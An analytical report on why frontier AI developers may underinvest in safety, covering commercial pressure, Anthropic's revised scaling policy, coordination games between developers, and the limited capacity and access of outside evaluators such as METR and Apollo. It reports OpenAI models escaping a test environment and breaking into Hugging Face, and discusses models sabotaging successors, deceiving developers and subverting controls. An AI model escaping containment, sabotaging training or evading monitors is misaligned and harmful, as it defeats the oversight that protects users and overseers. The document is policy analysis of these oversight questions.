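Investors have a strong interest in speed. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public at enormous valuations, and Mills reports that they must keep producing better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and investors will want a profit on that money.

Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If it delayed a new model by six months, many customers would go on using the older ones, so it would lose less than 80 per cent of its sales. But some customers would move to a rival with a newer model, and Anthropic would still have to pay for its chips. The company has warned that if growth is slower than it expects, these fixed costs could strain its finances and raise the risk of default,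 according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that could once afford to delay a model can therefore give up much of its freedom to do so by committing to such costs, which turns a decision about priorities into a financial constraint.

In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were uncertain and did not disclose how much it spent on it (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It said it had to divide limited funds among compute, expensive staff and safety, and described a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In the public version, it acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors.

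The company also described the cost of releasing a model too soon. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that models might develop so quickly that the company lacked time to evaluate and safeguard them. If it discovered a dangerous capability after release, it might have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Careful testing can therefore save the company money, which gives it a reason to test even if nobody requires it to.

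These passages are weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned. The prospectus is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. It is therefore a much better guide to the costs Anthropic would bear than to the harm its decisions might do to others.

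Shareholders cannot order Anthropic to hurry, because the founders can outvote them. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Some investors may pay less for the shares for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Shareholders can still apply pressure through the share price, which affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth.

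Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that commercial interests always win. In a reply to one critic, Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, he listed several costly decisions, including delaying the general release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models by about four months while the company strengthened its cyber safeguards. Such decisions rule out the crudest version of the priority view, in which a developer never gives up revenue for safety, but they leave open whether it gives up enough.

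### Whether safety teams could use more money

A low safety budget does not prove that a company gives safety a low priority, because there may be too few worthwhile projects or too few people able to run them. Higher pay does not quickly create more specialists, and new staff need supervision from experienced researchers, who then have less time for their own work. A company that quickly spent another billion dollars in response to criticism might waste much of it.

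This reply is most convincing for research that depends on rare skills and least convincing for time, because a company needs no extra specialists to delay a model's release by a month. It may become weaker as AI systems take over more research. According to Nolan, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A company that can turn compute into trustworthy research with fewer people has less reason to cite a staff shortage for not using more compute on safety.

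Records of what safety teams requested, received and used would be the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If priority is the constraint, the records should show managers refusing or postponing projects that already had a method and staff because a product team wanted the chips. If the constraint is a shortage of people or ideas, they should show that managers approved most requests, while allocated compute stood idle and well-paid posts remained empty.

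A budget increase would also help test which constraint applies. If it had been money or compute, a safety team should soon complete more experiments and tests. If it had been people, salaries and unspent funds would rise first, and output would rise only after the company had trained new staff. A fair comparison would also include the teams that improve the company's models. If those teams doubled in size within a year while safety teams with similar skill requirements barely grew, a general shortage of researchers would be a poor explanation for the safety teams' slow growth.

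The reported refusals of requests from OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest that the company gave the team's work low priority. Total spending figures could not show whether low priority or a lack of capacity limits safety work at today's developers, because a safety team whose requests managers refuse may spend the same amount as one that cannot fill its posts.

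## The view that no developer can act alone

A developer may have a working method, enough money and willing managers, and still hold back because its rivals would not follow. According to the third view, this blocks the most demanding safety measures, such as security strict enough to slow research or a long delay to a powerful model. A developer could manage these measures if its competitors accepted similar burdens. If it acted alone, it would lose customers and researchers to those competitors, and the world might be hardly any safer.

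How much a lone developer achieves depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through an accident with their own model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent, so acting alone removes more than 40 per cent of the danger. If both do so, the total falls to about 2 per cent.

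Now suppose the danger comes from a terrorist who needs one capable model and will use whichever is easier to misuse. If the two models are equally capable and only one has safeguards, he will use the other, and the developer that acted alone will have achieved almost nothing. The view that no developer can act alone is therefore more convincing for misuse and theft than for accidents. Its supporters would add that a cautious developer that falls behind also loses influence over what others build.

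### What Anthropic no longer promises to do alone

Anthropic made the fullest case for this view when it rewrote its frontier safety framework in February 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and required it to pause if those measures were not ready in time.

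Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists both for each of four capability thresholds.

| When models can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
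| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend the current protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security at about SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
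| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of development work, assess the models' behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves, probably with security at about SL4 |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself for known weapons and for sabotage, though it does not guarantee this. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about the future but did not weaken any protection it already had. SL4 security is the clearest example of a weakened promise.

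Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments now put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and that its case for asking them to act was weak because its tests were inconclusive. It also worried that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, citing RAND's judgment about SL5. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining those requirements loosely, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

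These reasons combine two constraints, a lack of technical knowledge and competitive pressure. If nobody knows how to build a defence, an agreement between developers will not produce one, although a joint pause might give engineers time to develop it. SL4 is a better example of the third view, because RAND thought it was achievable but expected it to slow a developer down. A company can accept that delay more easily if its rivals are equally slow.

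### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, that meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
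- **Competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the case that most worries supporters of the third view. Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors, so it would have no duty to delay. The promises also require strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information.

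Anthropic has since partly filled the gap with a statement of intent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic had already added this statement in April and called it mostly a clarification.

Version 3.4 also has a new definition of "highly capable". The term applies if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were keeping progress steady while other sources of progress declined.

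Anthropic may already have met its threshold for accelerated AI research. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording in its prospectus from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. This is weak evidence, since an AI system wrote the article and relied on another organisation's account of the prospectus. If the report is correct, the first two promises now depend only on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

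Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also had to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. The company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it set no conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect through its definition of risk. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model cannot do so if a competitor's model already makes the same catastrophe possible.

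OpenAI's clause allowed the company to weaken its strong safeguards only after confirming a rival's lapse. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only once it has evidence that its rivals are being careful or that it is ahead of them. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because OpenAI's clause then keeps the strong safeguards in place, while Anthropic doesn't have to add stronger ones.

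### What replaced the older promises

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is one of two kinds of document that the company now publishes in the hope of putting pressure on itself. It lists goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company reports on its progress and tries not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic explains that safety work needs help, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, which supports the second view as much as the third.

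Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed its goal of rivalling the bug bounty with automated tests. Anthropic graded this result itself. The goal required nothing from competitors, so meeting it shows that the company can keep a promise of this kind but reveals little about the more expensive measures.

Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, sets out eight claims about the danger from misaligned models. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic used to promise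 that it would pause in such a case. Now it can go ahead, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

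### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and helped design the first policies of this kind in 2023, defends the change. He says he wanted these policies to push companies to finish their safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A pause by one company was never a main purpose, in his account. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's filters against biological misuse harder to get around. Making them robust required many busy departments to cooperate, and the policy gave those departments a common goal.

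The policy had much less effect on preparations for the next level. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, except a pause that might last for years or restrictions with a similar effect. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He does not think such a pause would have been right for Anthropic. It might have been if other developers were certain to do the same, but he considers that implausible. He also expects that a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be crying wolf. He can imagine a lone pause someday being the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want to promise one in advance.

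This view reflects Karnofsky's general distrust of rigid promises. If a company bases a promise on a bad prediction, its staff must spend their time satisfying the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense, and their colleagues come to resent safety work. Karnofsky would rather get the most risk reduction for a given cost to the business.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and pause, keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the last option. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive measures.

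The escape clause had been in the policy from the beginning, but in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Because of this clause, Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think that dropping the promise makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum of staff or investment for its roadmap, since that promise would not depend on rivals.

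Other critics consider the broken promise itself the main harm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it made later coordination harder, both between developers and with governments. A commenter in the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. In the second part of his critique, thezvi says the new version is a plan of action and advises readers to treat it that way. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow its own industry-wide recommendations, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

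Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, as quoted in *anthropic responsible scaling policy v3*. Dropping the promise did little harm if it was always empty, but the employees' assurances suggest that it had value, because people inside and outside the company planned around it. How much that loss matters depends on whether developers would cooperate if they trusted each other.

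### A two-developer game

Two simple games show when trust is enough. In both, two developers decide at the same time whether to implement an expensive safety measure. The table shows one developer's payoff, and the other developer faces the same numbers.

| What happens | First game | First game with a penalty of 2 for skipping | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both implement | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| This developer implements alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
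| This developer skips alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both skip | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by skipping the measure, whatever its rival does. If the rival implements the measure, the developer gets 4 by skipping and 3 by implementing. If the rival skips, the developer gets 1 by skipping and 0 by implementing. Both therefore skip and get 1 each, although each would have received 3 if both had implemented the measure. A promise from the rival to implement does not help, because a developer that believes the promise still gains by skipping.

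A penalty of 2 for skipping makes implementing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival implements, skipping now brings 2 instead of 4, while implementing brings 3. If the rival skips, skipping brings −1, while implementing brings 0. Any penalty greater than 1 would be enough if every offender were punished. If a regulator caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be greater than 2. California's fines are probably too small to have this effect on Anthropic.

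If the game repeats, the developers might also punish each other for skipping the safety measure. A developer that skips it gains 1 now, but if its rival never cooperates again, it loses 2 in every later round. In the notation of Downs and colleagues, it will keep cooperating if 1 ≤ 2(*δ* + *δ*² + …), which holds when *δ* is at least one third. Punishment works only if rivals notice the cheating and there are later rounds. A developer that expects the next model to give it a permanent lead has little to fear from later punishment.

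In the second game, which economists call an assurance game, a developer prefers implementing together (4) to skipping alone (3). It still skips if it expects its rival to skip, because skipping then yields 1 and implementing yields 0. If it believes the rival will implement with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from implementing and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from skipping, so it implements when *q* is more than one half. No penalty for skipping is necessary, but each developer needs good reason to believe the other will implement.

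Trust is harder to establish when there are more developers. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and it benefits from implementing only if all five do the same. If it needs at least an even chance that they all will, it must be about 87 per cent confident in each, because 0.87⁵ is roughly one half. One company's broken promise could end cooperation in this game but would change nothing in the first, so thezvi's criticism is especially serious here.

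### Which game developers are in

The answer probably depends on the measure. Biological misuse filters fit neither game well, because Anthropic installed them alone at a cost it found reasonable, and some competitors followed. The games better describe SL4 security or a long pause, where a developer acting alone might lose a great deal.

For those measures, Anthropic presents itself as a player in the second game. Such a player would promise to match careful competitors, as Anthropic does. But statements are poor evidence, because a player in the first game also gains if its rival implements, so it would praise cooperation just as much. It would be better evidence if a developer carried out an expensive measure when it had good reason to trust its rivals and could have gained by skipping the measure.

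Karnofsky's position suggests a mixture of the two games. Anthropic blames a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Both could be right if Anthropic has the payoffs of the second game and a rival has those of the first. The rival would always skip, so Anthropic would skip too, even though it would have preferred to cooperate. Assurances would not help, because the rival's promise would be false. A penalty of 2 on the rival alone would be enough to make it implement, and Anthropic would follow.

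Developers may also overestimate how much they would lose by acting alone. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is hard to reconcile with the belief that investors always punish caution, though a single rise in the share price does not show that they welcomed the delay.

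### Calls for a coordinated pace

In July 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for coordination on the speed of AI development. Amodei repeated the call in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed that developers admit embedded assessors, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

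Anthropic could make that commitment alone because assessors cost little compared with a slowdown. Assessors could also make a slowdown easier to agree on by giving each company better evidence of what the others are doing. In the second game, that evidence might be the only thing missing. Agreeing on the pace itself is harder, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and developers might need a government's permission even to negotiate one.

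ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. If he is right, each company can judge for itself when to wait, and the third view exaggerates the problem. His example shows that a developer can delay one model alone, but a single delay sets a company back much less than years of slower research would. His opposition to a slowdown also makes a voluntary agreement less likely, because other companies would have to slow down without any assurance that Meta would do the same.

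Several leading developers, including Anthropic, later signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. The agreement is voluntary, so it may provide some assurance but adds no legal penalty. By the end of November, when Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, Amodei was asking for more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he wanted stronger risk assessments that also covered models in internal use, mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and measures to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention. Laws requiring these measures could bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, but they would not bind developers outside their jurisdiction, so Anthropic also recommends that countries harmonise their rules and the evidence they require.

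## The view that outside evaluators and regulators lack capacity

Few people can do the mandatory outside testing that Amodei asked for in November. Some safety measures, such as independent audits and agreements between rivals to slow down, are incomplete without an outside check. If nobody can do the checking, these measures stall even when developers are able and willing to do their part.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety work. Most are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026), while the leading developers employed thousands of people.

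An investigation last summer shows how the shortage can affect outside evaluators' work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examine the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. More people would have helped, but so would more days on site, which depended on OpenAI's invitations.

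### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs money that the developer does not control. A developer that pays for its own evaluation can reward a lenient report with another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point to less obvious ties in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, such as evaluators owning shares in a company they assess, particularly if they used to work there, or hoping for a job with it. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

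Outside evaluators and regulators also need skilled staff. In their guidelines on AI evaluation, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields as different as cybersecurity and mental health, and for audits that also examine the incentives inside a company. Developers want many of the same people and can offer them shares as well as salaries.

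Evaluators also need access. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, objects to this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) because a model might do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and evaluators cannot assess these by testing the model alone. METR proposed in October that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

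Finally, an evaluator needs the right to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to test the company's safety claims and increase transparency. An unpublished assessment can still help the company fix its mistakes, but it gives the public no reason to trust the result. A developer that could suppress unfavourable reports might gain undeserved trust by announcing that outsiders had examined its models.

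Money can eventually pay for staff, but only the developer or a law can grant an evaluator access or the right to publish.

### How large the sector is

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR can clearly afford to grow. It turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

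The sum is still tiny by the industry's standards. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $71 million in revenue every nine hours or so, on average.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Large accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture could supply many more people, though experience auditing accounts or ordinary software is not enough to prepare someone to find deception in an AI model.

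Governments also employ evaluators. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These bodies started with very different resources, though their starting figures are a poor guide to what each can do now. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI's predecessor, less than METR received in contributions that year. The European Commission said in the same year that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists.

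The workload of outside evaluators and regulators has grown. In 2026 an American executive order called for a process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models to cover. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run the evaluations, partly because it was unsure how much scrutiny its models would otherwise face from the National Security Agency. OpenAI and Anthropic already shared information with CAISI. If CAISI took on the evaluations without more staff, it would have less time for each model.

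Government evaluators can already measure some dangerous capabilities well. In April 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI released a version of the model to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that outsiders had no idea how good those safeguards were. Checking safeguards requires more information from the developer and further tests beyond those that measure what the model can do.

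### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The most detailed evidence about what limits outside checks comes from a programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company's internal models and systems. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
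| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a broader check of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

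Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so it may teach the model to deceive if deception earns rewards. METR's assignment therefore covers an important source of risk, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it if a model reasoned about subversion.

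To answer these questions, Apollo will receive relevant code and data, including records of the reasoning that models produced during training and the rewards they earned. It will also be able to question versions of a model saved at different stages of training. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would threaten security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable.

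OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers would rather hide.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But the company being assessed decides whether to confirm the remark, and an assessor without wider access may have no other way to check it.

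OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask for this simply because a finding makes it look bad, and Apollo can describe how the removals affect what readers can judge. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious fault and that some of the evidence is secret, but be unable to tell how strong the evidence is.

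These publication terms are better than those of an earlier trial. In that trial, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had.

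### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes several researchers who think the programme falls far short of this. Ordinary employees can talk to colleagues without prior approval, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem able to interview employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

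Some of the critics worked on safety at OpenAI until October, when the company fired three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak was the technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. In his last week there, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer, according to a statement that thezvi reproduces.

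The published terms support their main claim, although all three may resent their dismissal. Thezvi welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it does not fulfil the pledge. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that assessors will see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That statement describes the programme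 accurately, but it is a much weaker commitment than Altman's.

By December, the assessors were also complaining. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its report is consistent with the terms OpenAI and Apollo published in November.

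The developer has legitimate reasons to restrict access. An assessor might take secrets to a rival, and each additional person with access gives spies another target. But an assessor can interview staff and read most internal messages without being able to copy any weights. Security is therefore a better reason for supervising assessors' computers than for letting the company choose which staff they interview.

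### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did, but began with a commercial partner. In September it announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would pay for this work directly because it was important and urgent.

Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest. It said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". In October it was discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds to test "elements" of embedded evaluation. An evaluator with its own funds would find it easier to publish a harsh report, but it would still depend on Anthropic for access. The arrangement with Faculty could begin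 quickly because Anthropic was willing to pay and Accenture had people to send, so a lack of capacity did not prevent at least this first step.

### Laws that will increase demand

Most outside assessment is still voluntary. In September 2026, leading developers and President Trump signed the White House accord, a one-page agreement on self-policing. It encourages developers to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI presents its embedded assessments partly as a way to keep its commitments under the accord.

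State laws could create steadier demand for evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, which gives evaluators a little over a year to prepare. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that establishes standards for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define what counts as an adequate audit. Anthropic supported both bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them, although it would prefer a federal requirement.

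California borrowed the idea of verification organisations from Fathom, a policy non-profit. In Fathom's plan, the government licenses private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act includes a similar provision. Evaluators have a reason to be honest because the government can revoke their licences. Standards help developers and courts distinguish a serious audit from a superficial one.

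Rapidly growing demand for audits could also lower their quality. If every developer needs an audit by the same date and there are few good auditors, some developers will hire worse ones or accept a short audit. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations often do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan is more worried that companies will run voluntary tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both risks are smaller if the rules specify what the auditor must examine and the auditor publishes enough for others to judge the work.

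### Who should pay

The source of an evaluator's income affects both how independent it is and how fast it can grow.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | Quick to arrange, and the developer bears the cost | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Donations | The evaluator and the developer agree on a project | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | Donors may lose interest, and the developer can still refuse access |
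| Pooled levy | An independent fund | No single developer controls the evaluator's income | Developers may not join unless a law requires it |
| Public funding | A government agency | The state can combine money with legal powers | Budgets depend on politics, and public salaries may be too low |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could choose the agency that would give them the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI developers that contract directly with auditors could shop around in the same way. She wants companies and governments to pool the money for audits instead.

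Koivula and Tlaie explain how a pool might work, using Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as their model. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into a system that now inspects products from cars to medical devices.

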